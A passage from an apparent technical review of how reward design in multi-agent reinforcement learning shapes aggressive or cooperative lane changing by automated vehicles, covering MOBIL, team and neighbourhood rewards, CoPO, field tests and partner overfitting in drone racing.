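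ã_c − a_c + p(ã_n − a_n + ã_o − a_o) > Δa_th.

Here a is a vehicle's acceleration without the lane change, and ã is its acceleration with it. The subscripts c, n and o stand for the car changing lanes, its new follower and its old follower. The threshold Δa_th, typically 0.2 m/s², prevents lane changes for a trivial advantage. The politeness factor p is the weight on the two followers' changes in acceleration. MOBIL's separate safety limit on the new follower's braking still applies.

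Including the old follower matters because a car makes room in the lane it leaves. Suppose a lane change raises the car's acceleration by 0.5 m/s², lowers the new follower's by 1.5 and raises the old follower's by 1. The car changes lanes at any politeness (p) below 0.6. If the old follower gained nothing, the car would change lanes only at a politeness below 0.2. At p = 0.5, a car will also give up 0.1 m/s² of its own acceleration to move aside and let the driver behind gain 1.

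*Modeling lane-changing decisions with MOBIL* (2009) uses a politeness factor, p, that can make drivers anything from purely egoistic to cooperative. The factor can also be negative, which *Effects of Controller Heterogeneity on Autonomous Vehicle Traffic* (2020) describes as aggressiveness. At p = −0.2, a car that gains nothing from a lane change still makes it if the new follower loses 2 m/s² of acceleration. Such a driver seeks the follower's loss, whereas a purely selfish one is indifferent to it. A policy trained only on its own speed corresponds to p = 0.

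At ordinary settings, MOBIL would not prevent the cut-in from the worked example. Slowing by 1 m/s takes only gentle braking, well within the safety limit. The incentive rule also leaves out the second and third cars behind. If the accelerations were in the same proportion as the distances, the new follower would lose as much as the driver gained, and the politeness factor p would have to be close to 1 to stop the manoeuvre, while typical values run from 0 to 0.5. A politeness factor of 1/3 therefore gives less protection than a weight of 1/3 on everyone affected.

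### How much a real lane change costs

Hou, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *On the precise quantification of the impact*, measured the effect of 228 lane changes on Japanese expressways. They compared the speed of each car behind the lane-changer with that of the car ahead of the gap, and counted only differences that exceeded the normal fluctuations before the manoeuvre. These are the averages:

| | New lane | Old lane |
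|---|---|---|
| Total distance gained or lost by followers | −10.8 m | +4.7 m |
| Vehicles affected | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Duration | 23.8 s | 25 s |

The combined loss is about six metres, compared with 30 in the worked example. If a driver gained ten metres from an average lane change, the whole group would be about four metres better off. The worked example therefore describes a manoeuvre that causes an unusually large loss, although it realistically assumes that several cars lose distance.

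The measured loss is surprisingly small, at less than two metres for each affected car in the new lane. This may be partly because drivers who can choose when to move tend to pick gaps larger than they need. The method also subtracts an allowance for normal fluctuations from each car's loss. Hou and colleagues excluded compulsory lane changes, such as merges, and any case in which a car behind then moved into either lane. These exclusions isolate the effect of one manoeuvre, but they leave out chain reactions and the forced merges that matter most in dense traffic.

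Lane changes can do more harm at a bottleneck, where a lost gap means fewer cars get through. Once a queue forms, traffic often leaves it at a lower rate than the road could carry before, which traffic engineers call the capacity drop. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capacity drop accounting for microscopic vehicle interaction effects*, cite reductions of 3% to 18% at different bottlenecks. They used drone footage from two sites in Nanjing to study one cause, drivers' delay in accelerating again after braking. Sudden braking by the car ahead or an aggressive lane change can trigger this delay.

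A driver who responds τ seconds late leaves an extra gap of

(v_f − v₀)τ,

where v₀ is the speed in the queue and v_f the speed beyond it. In one group of cars, two drivers were about 3.5 and 4.2 seconds late. If the queue moves at 30 km/h and the road beyond it at 80 km/h, a delay of 3.5 seconds leaves a gap of nearly 50 metres. One of the Nanjing sites had a peak flow of 2,080 vehicles an hour per lane, which at 80 km/h puts cars about 38 metres apart. The gap therefore wastes room for at least one car. It can shrink if another disturbance further ahead slows the cars in front, but otherwise it persists once everyone is driving at full speed.

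Jin (2018), in *A kinematic wave theory of lane-changing traffic flow*, estimated the effect of lane changes more directly. The model counts a car twice while it is changing lanes, on the assumption that it takes up space in both. If cars spend a share ε of their travel time changing lanes, capacity falls by 1 − 1/(1 + ε), or about 9% when ε is 0.1. Using 75 minutes of recorded traffic on Interstate 80 near San Francisco, Jin estimated a loss of about 8% if a lane change is defined as a sideways movement of one car's width, and 18% if it is defined as one and a half. The estimate depends heavily on this definition and on the assumption that a car changing lanes uses twice the space. Jin adds that lane changes in light traffic can increase flow by spreading cars more evenly across lanes.

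A preliminary study from Melbourne also supports this. *Measuring the Impact of Weaving on Motorway Capacity* (Zurlinden, 2025) compared seven motorway sections where joining and leaving traffic cross. Capacity was about five percentage points lower for every additional 0.1 compulsory lane changes per vehicle per kilometre. This relationship explained 72% of the variation between sites, but seven sites on two motorways are too few to rule out other differences in road layout as the cause.

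Not everyone accepts that capacity drops when a queue forms. *Revisiting the empirical fundamental relationship of traffic flow for highways* (2021) lists published drops of 2% to 25%, but also describes work by Anderson and Davis, who found no evidence of a drop at three bottlenecks in California. They averaged data from before and after queues formed over several hundred days, so unusual days are less likely to have influenced the result.

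Researchers who accept the drop disagree about how much of it comes from lane changes. It may instead occur because drivers keep longer gaps in congestion, and a car that joins a lane at matching speed can briefly raise the flow while the drivers around it tolerate short gaps. These studies also do not separate forced lane changes from considerate ones, so none of their percentages measures how much aggressive lane changes reduce the flow.

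Even so, they help explain why self-interest is a problem. The slowdown travels backwards through the traffic, away from the car that caused it. On an open road, that car has left before most of the delay occurs, so the delay has little effect on a policy that learns only from its own speed.

### Merging where nobody leaves a gap

*Driving in Dense Traffic with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Saxena, Bae and colleagues, 2019) was an early demonstration of a policy that learned to make others give way. The simulated car had to change lanes before a dead end, among 60 vehicles travelling at a few metres per second. Each car was 4 metres long, and the gaps between vehicles were only 0.5 to 3 metres. The target lane stayed full until the 40-second time limit, so the car could not wait for the traffic to pass.

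The other cars followed a version of the Intelligent Driver Model with a setting for cooperativeness. When the learning car edged into a neighbour's field of view, the neighbour had a fixed probability of slowing down, applied every 0.2 seconds. If the learning car was directly in front, the neighbour always gave way. The policy learned to probe the target lane repeatedly until a gap opened.

In this simulation, a driver can benefit from repeatedly trying to cut in. If a neighbour has only a 10% chance of slowing at each step, the chance that it slows at least once within two seconds is about 65%. A human driver in the neighbour's place might instead close the gap after the first attempt.

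The policy's reward penalised jerky driving and straying from the desired speed and position, added a bonus for each step in the target lane, and included a term that depended on the distance to the dead end. As printed, it had no term for how hard other cars had to brake.

Saxena and colleagues compared the policy with two planners that predict other vehicles' movements. One assumed constant speeds, and the other used a neural network to predict how nearby cars would move:

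| Method | Success in steady traffic | Success in stop-and-go traffic | Average time to merge in stop-and-go traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 87–90.5% | 80–87% | 16–18 s |
| Planner assuming constant speeds | 18–36% | 20–26% | 8–20 s |
| Planner with learned predictions | Not tested | 81–99% | 24–29 s |

The ranges cover cooperative, mixed and aggressive traffic, and two versions of the simpler planner. The planner with learned predictions had an easier test, since it only had to enter the target lane, while the others had to stay there for five seconds. Cars following MOBIL rarely started to change lanes.

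In the learned policy's successful merges, the smallest distance to another vehicle averaged only 0.30 to 0.38 metres. Between 10% and 20% of attempts failed because the car collided, left the road, reached the dead end or ran out of time. Saxena and colleagues do not report these failures separately, and they acknowledge that they cannot guarantee collision-free driving. They also did not measure how hard the other drivers braked, so it is unclear whether those drivers made room comfortably or had no choice.

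### Assertiveness and aggression

Under the definition used so far, almost all of these merges count as aggressive because they leave less than any reasonable safety margin. But a car that never makes another driver slow down would stay stuck at the dead end, possibly with a queue behind it. Whether a manoeuvre is necessary depends on the driver's alternatives.

One test is whether a driver who cared about everyone equally would make the same choice. With a weight of 1 on others' losses, the cut-in in the worked example is worth 10 − 30 = −20, so the driver should stay in lane. But if staying in lane meant missing an exit and losing a minute at 25 m/s, or 1,500 metres of progress, the cut-in would be worth making even with a weight of 49 on the three followers' combined loss of 30 metres.

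This comparison covers only lost time. A merge that saves a minute is still a bad choice if it carries a substantial risk of injury, or if a larger gap is coming behind. A driver who moves to the edge of the lane and waits lets the follower decide whether to make room, while one who swerves into a half-metre gap forces the follower to brake to avoid a crash. By this standard, it was reasonable for Saxena and colleagues' policy to prompt followers to open a gap. They did not report the speeds and braking needed to judge whether it was reasonable to take the gaps it did.

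### When self-interest benefits everyone

The best evidence against equating self-interest with aggression comes from Chen, Li and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Interest and Systemic Benefits*. They trained automated cars to choose lanes for the sake of their own speed, and found that traffic as a whole could benefit. At each step, a car received

R = w_speed·u − w_lane change·I,

where u is its own speed and I is 1 if it changes lanes and 0 otherwise. The reward included no measure of anyone else's speed.

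Chen and colleagues simulated a three-lane ring road, 1,000 metres long, in the traffic simulator SUMO. They tested four traffic densities, from about 15 to 43 vehicles per kilometre per lane, with automated cars making up 25%, 50% or 75% of the traffic. The learned policy controlled only the automated cars' lane changes. All vehicles used the Intelligent Driver Model to follow the car ahead, and the simulated human drivers changed lanes by SUMO's standard rules. In the baseline, the automated cars used those rules too.

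After 2,000 training episodes for each of the 12 combinations, the automated cars changed lanes less often than in the baseline. They tended to gather in the middle and left lanes and form platoons, groups of cars following one another closely. The simulated humans changed lanes more often and moved towards the right. Maximum flow rose at every share of automated cars:

| Share of automated cars | Increase in maximum flow, vehicles per hour per lane |
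|---|---|
| 25% | 90 |
| 50% | 130 |
| 75% | 98 |

For scale, 130 vehicles an hour is about 6% of the peak flow at the Nanjing site. Chen and colleagues also fitted a bargaining model to the results to estimate who benefited. In this model, each group needs a certain share of the road to travel as fast as it would in fully mixed traffic. If the two shares add up to less than the whole road, both groups can use the surplus to go faster. In the best fit, human drivers got 65% of this surplus and automated cars got 35%.

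This shows that drivers can pursue their own speed without making traffic worse. A car can gain speed by taking space from others, as in a cut-in, or by joining a group that uses space more efficiently. The second way also benefits the other drivers.

Much of the benefit, however, may come from an assumption about following distances. Chen and colleagues had automated cars keep a minimum of 1 second behind one another and 1.25 seconds behind a human, while humans always kept 1.5 seconds. Sorting the two groups into separate platoons therefore saves road space even if nobody drives more politely. A rough calculation for five-metre cars at 20 m/s, ignoring most details of the simulation, suggests that going from a random order to complete separation would raise the flow by about 62, 96 and 86 vehicles an hour at the three shares. These increases are similar in size to the simulated ones and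 also peak at 50%. If automated cars kept the same distances as humans, sorting would save no space.

The reward was also not purely selfish, because Chen and colleagues included the lane-change penalty partly to account for effects on surrounding traffic. They credit the penalty with reducing lane changes. In the worked example, a penalty of more than 10 points would stop the cut-in even if the driver gave no weight to the followers' losses. Chen and colleagues do not state the reward weights or the discount factor, and they did not test a version without the penalty, so we cannot tell how much of the benefit would remain if the cars were rewarded only for speed.

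The claim that both groups benefited also depends on a tolerance, because Chen and colleagues accepted a result if each group's average speed was no more than 4% below the baseline. Human drivers needed a tolerance of only 1%, so the larger losses fell on the automated cars, which were supposed to be pursuing their own speed. These losses are compatible with the increases in maximum flow, because the researchers measured flow over 250-metre stretches for eight seconds at a time, and a higher maximum on one stretch does not mean that the average car on the ring went faster. At some combinations of densities, both speed and flow fell.

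A ring road also gives even a selfish policy a reason to avoid causing slowdowns, if its horizon is long enough. With about 45 to 130 vehicles on a one-kilometre loop, a car that causes a slowdown can run into it again within a minute or so, whereas on an open motorway it would leave the slowdown behind. Chen and colleagues also left out fully congested traffic, where their theory predicts little room for mutual benefit, and had all the automated cars share one network.

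The study did not report how often cars forced others to brake, so the policy could have improved the overall flow while still making some aggressive lane changes. The result does show that self-interest alone is not enough to predict aggression, which also depends on whether a driver can gain speed without taking space from someone else, and on how much of the delay it causes ends up slowing it too.

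## Rewarding drivers for what happens to others

A policy that counts losses to the cars behind it can reject a cut-in that a selfish policy would make at any discount factor. The three main ways to include those losses in the reward are to give every car the same team reward, average the reward over nearby cars, or mix each car's own reward with its neighbours'. With suitable settings, each design removes the incentive for the harmful cut-in. The designs differ in how easily a car can learn which of its actions affected the reward.

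### One reward for the whole team

The simplest design gives all N learning cars the same reward at each step, the average of their individual rewards:

r_team = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N)/N.

In the earlier example, one driver gains 10 metres by cutting in and three followers lose 10 metres each. This changes the average for a team of N drivers by −20/N metres, which is always negative, so a fully trained policy would not cut in.

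The difficulty is credit assignment, or working out whose action changed the reward. Suppose each car's progress also varies for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of about 20 metres. A selfish learner needs about 16 examples of the cut-in before its own 10-metre gain equals two standard errors, however many cars are on the road. Under a team reward, it needs about 4N examples, where N is the number of cars, which is 16 for four cars and 160 for 40. With fewer examples, a car that cuts in just as a jam clears elsewhere gets credit for the jam clearing.

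In *Decentralized Cooperative Lane Changing at Freeway Weaving Areas*, Hou and Graf (2021) added up the cars' rewards instead of averaging them. Over a fixed stretch of road, the sum of all speeds is proportional to the traffic flow, so the summed reward encourages getting more cars through. They used SUMO to simulate a three-lane motorway section where joining and leaving traffic cross, with every car automated. Each car's reward combined its speed, a bonus for reaching the lane it needed early, and penalties for lane changes, unsafe lane-change attempts, short headways and emergency braking.

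Because the cars share the summed reward, a car that cuts in is also penalised when the driver behind brakes hard. But the penalty applies only to braking above 9 m/s², and the policy can brake at no more than 8 m/s², so only the simulator's own collision prevention can trigger it. In moderate and heavy congestion, the learned policy achieved higher throughput and fewer stops than SUMO's simulated human drivers. Hou and Graf did not train a selfish policy for comparison.

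Another way to make a team reward learnable is to divide the credit during training. QMIX, one of the algorithms that Han and colleagues tested with their hybrid reward, gives each car a value estimate Qᵢ and combines these into an estimate for the team, subject to

∂Q_total/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0.

In QMIX, raising one car's value estimate never lowers the team's, so each car can choose its own best action and the combination will also be best for the team. However, this means that the ranking of one car's actions in a given traffic situation cannot depend on what the others do. QMIX therefore cannot fully represent a situation where a car should take a gap only if the driver behind yields.

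*Multi-agent DRL-based Lane-Change Decision Model for Cooperative Platooning in Mixed Traffic* (Mu, Zhang and Park, 2026) uses QMIX to help automated cars find one another on a simulated three-lane motorway with 24 vehicles. The team reward adds terms for speed (weight 0.2), being in a platoon (0.3) and staying in one for at least three seconds (1.0). It subtracts penalties for collisions (5.0), short time-to-collision (1.0) and lane changes (0.5).

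With half the vehicles automated, the share of automated cars in platoons averaged 89%, compared with 79% for a rule that seeks out platoons and 70% for MOBIL. Estimated road capacity was 1,909 vehicles an hour per lane, compared with 1,884 and 1,809. As in the ring-road study by Chen and colleagues, some of this gain comes from assuming that automated cars follow one another at 1 second but follow human drivers at 1.5 seconds.

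The "team" in this reward includes only the automated cars. When a human driver has to brake for a cut-in, the reward falls only if there is a collision or the braking also slows an automated car. The learned policies had no collisions in testing, but this cannot be attributed to the reward alone, because a filter blocked any lane change when the time-to-collision with a vehicle in the target lane was below 2.5 seconds.

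Sharing a reward did not by itself reduce lane changes. When Mu and colleagues removed the platoon terms and a second filter that suppressed unhelpful lane changes, the cars made about five lane changes each in 80 seconds. With the platoon terms restored, they made about two.

### Averaging over nearby cars

A local reward leaves out cars that are too far away to be affected:

r_local,i = (sum of rⱼ over car i and its close neighbours)/(number of cars in that group).

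If the group consists of the driver and all three followers, the reward for the cut-in is (10 − 30)/4 = −5 metres, however many other cars are on the road. If it contains only the driver and the first follower, the reward is (10 − 10)/2 = 0, so it does not discourage the cut-in. A smaller neighbourhood reduces noise but leaves out more of the harm.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Lane Changing of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, tested this design in highway-env on a two-lane, 520-metre road with up to six automated cars and six simulated human drivers. The simulated drivers followed MOBIL with a politeness of zero in the main tests. Each automated car's reward weighted collisions at 200, headway at 4, and speed and comfort at 1 each.

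The headway term protects a follower. It is the logarithm of the distance to the car ahead divided by a desired distance, so halving a follower's gap lowers its reward by 4 × ln 2, or about 2.8 points a step. The speed term can give the car that cuts in at most 1 point. In a group of these two cars, the cut-in lowers their average reward unless the car that cuts in also gains a lot of headway. This protection covers only automated followers, because the formula gives human drivers no reward to include in the average.

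Policies trained on the local reward scored higher than those trained on a team reward at all three traffic densities, and the gap widened as the number of vehicles rose. This fits the credit-assignment argument, but Zhou and colleagues trained with only two random seeds. They also describe their method as consistently better than other algorithms, although their own results are mixed:

| Automated cars | Local-reward method | Multi-agent deep Q-learning |
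|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 58.0 | 47.5 |
| 2–4 | 44.7 | 51.6 |
| 4–6 | 32.6 | 48.5 |

These are average rewards per episode. Rewards varied much less with the local-reward method, with a standard deviation of 8 to 11 compared with 24 to 33. Zhou and colleagues did not train any cars only on their own rewards, so the experiment compares two ways of sharing rewards but cannot measure the benefit of sharing them.

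### Setting the balance with an angle

Social value orientation, a measure from social psychology, makes the degree of concern for others adjustable. A driver with angle φ receives

r = cos φ × (own reward) + sin φ × (neighbours' reward).

At 0° the driver values only its own reward, and at 45° it gives equal weight to its own reward and its neighbours'. At 90° it values only its neighbours' reward, and at −90° it gains from their losses.

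The same angle can mean very different things, depending on how the designer calculates the neighbours' reward. The undiscounted cut-in gives these results:

| Neighbours' reward | Angle needed to prevent the cut-in |
|---|---|
| Sum over the three followers | 18° |
| Average over the three followers | 45° |
| Average over the driver and all three followers | 63° |
| Average over the driver and the first follower | No angle up to 90° |

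Summing the followers' losses gives each one a weight of tan φ relative to the driver's gain, while averaging over three followers gives each a third of that weight. Papers that report an angle without the formula and the size of the neighbourhood therefore leave out most of what a reader needs to judge how heavily the reward weighs losses to other drivers.

### Coordinated Policy Optimization

Choosing φ by hand requires many training runs. Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization*, developed a method, CoPO for short, that learns the angle along with the policy. They first trained simulated cars with random angles between 0° and 90°, and included each car's angle in its observations. When they then gave all the cars the same angle in a roundabout, the success rate peaked at a certain angle. CoPO searches for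 the best distribution of angles automatically:

1. Each new car draws its φ from a bell-shaped distribution. The distribution starts with a mean of zero, so the cars are selfish on average.
2. The cars drive with one shared policy, and the simulator records each car's reward and the average reward of the cars within 10 metres of it.
3. Separate critics estimate the future own reward and the future neighbourhood reward. From these, the algorithm calculates two advantages, A_own and A_near.
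4. PPO updates the policy using cos φ × A_own + sin φ × A_near.
5. The algorithm then adjusts the mean and spread of φ to raise the average reward of all the cars.

The last step relies on the chain rule:

(effect of φ on everyone's reward) = (effect of the policy on everyone's reward) × (effect of φ on the policy).

A third critic, which estimates the average reward of all cars, supplies the first factor. The second comes from the policy update, because a slightly larger φ would have changed the combined advantage by −sin φ × A_own + cos φ × A_near. At φ = 0 this is A_near. The angle therefore rises if giving more weight to neighbours' rewards would have changed the policy in a way that helps all cars. In training, the mean angle rose gradually in all five test environments, at different rates.

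The environments held between 10 and 40 cars at the start, each of which controlled its own steering and acceleration. A car succeeded if it reached its destination without crashing or leaving the road. Peng and colleagues trained each method eight times and report these average success rates:

| Environment | Cars at start | Own reward only | Neighbourhood reward only | Average reward of all cars | CoPO |
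|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout | 40 | 70.8% | 65.7% | 0% | 73.7% |
| Intersection without lights | 30 | 60.5% | 66.8% | 0% | 79.0% |
| Tollgate | 40 | 82.9% | 57.3% | 0% | 86.1% |
| Bottleneck | 20 | 72.4% | 71.6% | 0% | 79.7% |
| Car park | 10 | 61.1% | 6.3% | 0% | 65.0% |

This study compares selfish and shared rewards in dense traffic more directly than the others in this section. CoPO did best in every setting, with the largest gain at the intersection, where selfish cars rushed into the middle and blocked one another. Used on its own, the neighbourhood reward beat the selfish reward only at the intersection.

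As a control, Peng and colleagues also trained cars with φ drawn from a fixed, narrow distribution around zero, which is close to pure self-interest. These cars succeeded 10 points more often at the intersection and 22 points less often at the tollgate than cars trained only on their own reward. If such a small change in the reward can change the results this much, CoPO's advantage of three or four points in three of the environments may not come from the angle it learned, though its 18.5-point gain at the intersection is harder to explain this way.

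Peng and colleagues attribute the complete failure of the team reward to the difficulty of connecting one car's behaviour with everyone's average reward. Team size cannot be the whole reason, since training failed even with 10 cars in the car park, while Mu and colleagues succeeded with a team of up to 12. Another likely reason is that the CoPO cars had to learn to steer from scratch, whereas the platooning cars only had to choose lanes and a conventional controller did the rest.

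CoPO did not eliminate aggressive driving. The trained cars yielded, queued and reversed to make room, but they also cut in. In one recorded case, a car tried to force its way across another's path, the other car held its course, and they crashed. Peng and colleagues do not report how often cars cut in under each reward, so the higher success rates are only indirect evidence of more considerate driving.

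A second, much smaller comparison is harder to interpret. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning-based Control in a Yield-sign Controlled Intersection*, Gujgiczer and Szabó (2026) trained a single car on its own reward and four cars on the average of their rewards, at an intersection in highway-env. The single car learned a "risky and blind" policy of crossing as fast as possible, which often ended in a collision unless the other cars adjusted their speed.

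The single car drove among ten or more scripted vehicles, though, while the four cars had the intersection to themselves. A short horizon may also have contributed to the recklessness. One version of the policy made five decisions a second with γ = 0.9, which gives an effective horizon of two seconds. Its crash penalty of 5 equalled only one second of the maximum speed reward.

### Altruistic cars among human drivers

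Rewarding automated cars for one another's progress helps human drivers only if the reward also counts the human drivers' progress. In *Learning-based social coordination to improve safety and robustness of cooperative autonomous vehicles*, Valiente, Toghi and colleagues (2022) trained automated cars to consider the interests of all nearby vehicles. One of their examples is a car joining a busy motorway. If the automated cars on the motorway are selfish, the joining driver has to hope that a human driver slows down, or cut in without knowing whether one will. Altruistic cars can coordinate to open a gap for the joining car.

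The cars learned from experience in simulation how people drive, without an explicit model of human drivers. Valiente and colleagues conclude that social coordination becomes more important as surrounding traffic becomes more aggressive. They also point out that an aggressive driver may not be selfish but may still be hard to cooperate with.

Relying on other drivers to cooperate can add risk. Suppose that waiting for a large gap is worth 2 points, while moving into a small one is worth 10 if the other driver makes room and −100 if not. Moving is the better choice only if the other driver makes room at least 93% of the time. Valiente and colleagues therefore added a safety component that removes high-risk actions from the policy's choices. Because this component, like the filters in the platooning study, can also prevent crashes, a low crash rate does not show that the social reward alone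 made the cars safe.

A car that weighs everyone equally does not have to let others push in front of it, though a common objection is that people will exploit considerate cars this way. Suppose a human driver tries to cut in on an automated car with two other cars behind it. The human would gain 10 metres and the three others would lose 10 each, a net loss of 20 metres, so the automated car would not open the gap. If the human forces the issue and a crash is likely, the car has to brake, as would a car that weighs only its own progress.

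This reply fails if the reward leaves out the cars behind. If it counts only the human and the automated car, the human's gain cancels out the automated car's loss, and any extra weight on the human's reward favours giving way. A reward meant to discourage exploitation should therefore count every driver in the queue, including those who never interact with the person pushing in.

CoPO offers some evidence that considerate policies can cope with less cooperative traffic. When simple rules controlled 75% of the vehicles, CoPO's success rate at the intersection was 82%, compared with 54% for the selfish policy. At the tollgate, the figures were 85% and 40%. In the car park, however, CoPO's success rate fell to 39%, below the selfish policy's 50%. None of these tests measures exploitation directly, because the rule-based drivers could not learn that automated cars give way, as people who meet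 the same kind of car every day could.

### Comparing possible futures

Two systems from 2026 make a team reward easier to learn from by comparing alternative futures that start from the same traffic situation. Luck that affects all alternatives equally cancels out in the comparison.

*SCORP* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) first trains a planner to imitate recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The planner generates joint trajectories for up to 32 road users by starting from random noise and refining it step by step. It is then improved with reinforcement learning. At each decision, the planner produces ten possible futures. Each future's score covers collisions, leaving the road and progress, and is averaged over the controlled vehicles. Training makes the futures with above-average scores more likely.

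When the ten scores are almost the same, the differences are mostly noise, so the method discards the group. Without this rule and a related one for small differences, training collapsed after about 500,000 steps.

In simulations of real traffic scenes, this second stage of training reduced the collision rate from 2.04% to 1.89% and the off-road rate from 1.68% to 1.36%, while average speed rose from 8.36 to 8.61 m/s. The change in collision rate is only slightly larger than the variation between repeated tests. A version trained without traffic that reacted to it reached 8.98 m/s but had a collision rate of 2.18%.

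SCORP's reward counts everyone's progress but covers only four seconds, so it can leave out some of the delay a cut-in causes. In the worked example, the driver gains 8 metres in the first four seconds. If the slowdown reaches the three followers after one, two and three seconds, they lose 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 metres by then. The cut-in therefore raises the team reward by 2 metres, although the group eventually loses 20.

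*CoopDistill* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a conventional planner that chooses accelerations along fixed paths. A learned policy then suggests changes to each automated car's acceleration, timing and path. Before the cars act, the system simulates both the original and the changed plan from the current situation. It uses the changed plan only if the simulated result has no new collisions, no collision involving an automated car, no violation of road or vehicle limits, and at least as much overall progress as the original plan.

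The team reward counts the remaining distance of every vehicle, including those with human drivers. It also gives points for vehicles that finish and subtracts points for vehicles still waiting and for unsafe outcomes. Fang and colleagues tested the system with 6 to 12 vehicles at a time. These are the percentages of test drives in which every vehicle got through safely:

| Road | Conventional planner | Standard multi-agent PPO | CoopDistill |
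|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | 86.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Roundabout | 71.7% | 97.1% | 98.8% |
| Intersection | 86.9% | 78.5% | 89.0% |

CoopDistill had no collisions involving automated cars. On average, it used the learned suggestions for 69% of decisions and the conventional plan for the rest. Comparing futures assigns credit to a whole set of coordinated actions, not to an individual car. It also depends on predicting how people will respond, and Fang and colleagues leave uncertain driver responses and communication delays to future work.

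Neither study trained its system on selfish rewards for comparison. The results support these ways of training cooperative planners, but they do not show how much of the improvement comes from including other drivers' outcomes in the reward.

### When cars yield too much

A car at φ = 90° would give up 50 metres of its own progress to save another driver one metre. Even moderate altruism can cause needless delay if the reward includes the cars ahead of a driver but not those queuing behind. Peng and colleagues cite unreasonable self-sacrifice as a reason not to train every car purely for the group.

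There is some evidence of excess caution in practice. In light traffic, the policy trained by Hou and Graf had slightly longer travel times and lower throughput than simulated human drivers. The researchers suggest that the cars learned to drive conservatively in congestion and kept doing so when the road was clear. If so, the caution came from the training traffic as much as from the shared reward.

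Caution can also be temporary. In one left-turn scene, SCORP's planner initially caused a collision. After a million steps of reinforcement learning, it avoided the crash by yielding, but traffic moved more slowly. After ten million steps, several vehicles drove more decisively, still without a crash. One scene can't show how common this pattern is, but it is a reason not to judge a social reward by a partly trained policy.

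CoPO limits how much a car sacrifices for others. It adjusts the angle φ to raise the average reward of all cars, including the one that yields, so φ should stop rising when yielding would lower that car's reward by more than it raises the other cars' rewards combined. This limit is only as good as the individual rewards, because if they leave out waiting time or comfort, the learned φ won't reflect those either.

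A shared reward also does not determine which car goes first when two meet. The cars still need a convention, such as a priority rule, and the reward provides one only if the designer adds it.

### Measuring other people's rewards

A simulated car can receive a reward based on its neighbours' speed because the simulator computes that speed. On a real road, a car cannot observe whether the driver behind is late for work or found a lane change frightening. This matters less after training, because the policy then needs only its observations to choose an action. Once trained, CoPO's cars, for example, drive using local observations, without reward information from their neighbours.

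Choosing what to count during training is the harder problem. Speed, progress and braking can be measured, but each captures only part of what people care about. A reward based on speed that didn't also count forced braking would barely penalise a driver for making another car brake sharply, as long as that car quickly sped up again.

In November 2022, the CIRCLES consortium tested a related approach on a public motorway, putting 100 cars into rush-hour traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville to smooth out stop-and-go waves. It had trained its learned controller in simulation with a reward that penalised fuel use, including that of the human-driven cars behind. Without the penalty for the followers' fuel use, the controller could have saved its own fuel by making them burn more. Limits on the following gap kept it from saving fuel by stopping or falling far behind the car ahead.

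Cut-ins make this kind of smoothing harder, because a car needs a large gap to absorb the braking ahead, and other drivers are more likely to move into a large gap. Suppose a controlled car travels at 15 m/s with a gap of 45 metres. If a five-metre car merges halfway along, the controlled car has 20 metres left. To restore the original gap, it has to drive 1 m/s slower than the car in front for 25 seconds, which delays everyone behind it. If drivers keep filling the gap, the delay can outweigh the benefit of smoother traffic.

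The Nashville controller adjusted only speed and following distance, through the cars' adaptive cruise control, while people steered and decided when to change lanes. The test therefore shows that a controller trained to account for the drivers behind can operate in real traffic, but it gives no evidence about whether such a reward would keep a policy from learning to cut in. Testing that would require training a policy that chooses its own lane changes, once with the following drivers' losses in its reward and once without.

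## Overfitting to training partners, and what large-scale self-play shows

If every driver a policy meets in training makes room for it, the policy can learn to cut in dangerously, even with a long horizon, a large crash penalty and a reward that counts other drivers' losses.

### Private conventions

Suppose two groups of cars train separately. In group A, the car changing lanes goes first and the follower makes room. In group B, the follower keeps its speed and the car changing lanes waits for a larger gap. Both conventions are stable, and neither group crashes in its own tests. The problem appears when the groups share a road:

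| Car changing lanes | Follower | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | The car merges into a short gap |
| A | B | Neither gives way, and they collide |
| B | A | The follower would make room, but the car waits |
| B | B | The car waits for a larger gap |

Suppose a successful merge scores 5 points more than waiting and a crash scores 100 points less. Cutting in is then worthwhile only if fewer than about 5% of followers hold their speed. Once group A has settled on its convention, no followers hold their speed in training, so checking whether the follower is slowing down earns its cars no extra reward. A longer horizon would not help, and neither would raising the crash penalty to 10,000, because a penalty that no longer occurs in training can't influence what the policy learns.

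Whether a lane change forces a follower to brake hard depends on how soon the follower reacts. Suppose a car merges 10 metres ahead of a follower that is closing at 5 m/s. If the follower brakes at once, it needs only 1.25 m/s² to avoid a collision. If it reacts after one second, it needs 2.5 m/s², and after 1.5 seconds it needs 5 m/s². After two seconds the cars touch. Time-to-collision at the moment of the merge is two seconds in every case, so it does not measure whether the follower expected the manoeuvre.

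Sisask and colleagues' simulated cars had a convention of this kind at a side road, where the car with priority gave way more often than not. Researchers could expose such a convention by putting policies from separate training runs on the same road and comparing their crash rates with those of each group on its own.

### Four drones and one gate

The clearest measurements of partner overfitting come from drone racing. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained 220-gram drones to fly three laps of a 75-metre circuit with seven gates. Each gate is 1.5 metres square, and the drones reach 22 m/s. A crash usually ends a drone's race. The completion rate is the share of the 21 gate passages that a drone completes.

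The first policies trained could not observe opponents, and each learned the fastest line round an empty track. When four copies of such a policy raced in simulation, they all followed the same line from slightly different starting positions, and the probability of a collision at the first gate was 85%.

Next, Geles and colleagues trained four drones together, each with its own network and a view of the other three. These drones avoided one another almost perfectly because they had settled on paths that didn't conflict. The researchers then raced each policy against copies of itself. Four copies of a drone that had learned to pass on the left, for example, would all go left, and completion fell to about 60%.

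This is a clear case of partner overfitting, because the two tests differed only in how the opponents behaved. The track, the reward and the number of drones were the same, and the policies could observe their opponents.

### Training against a league

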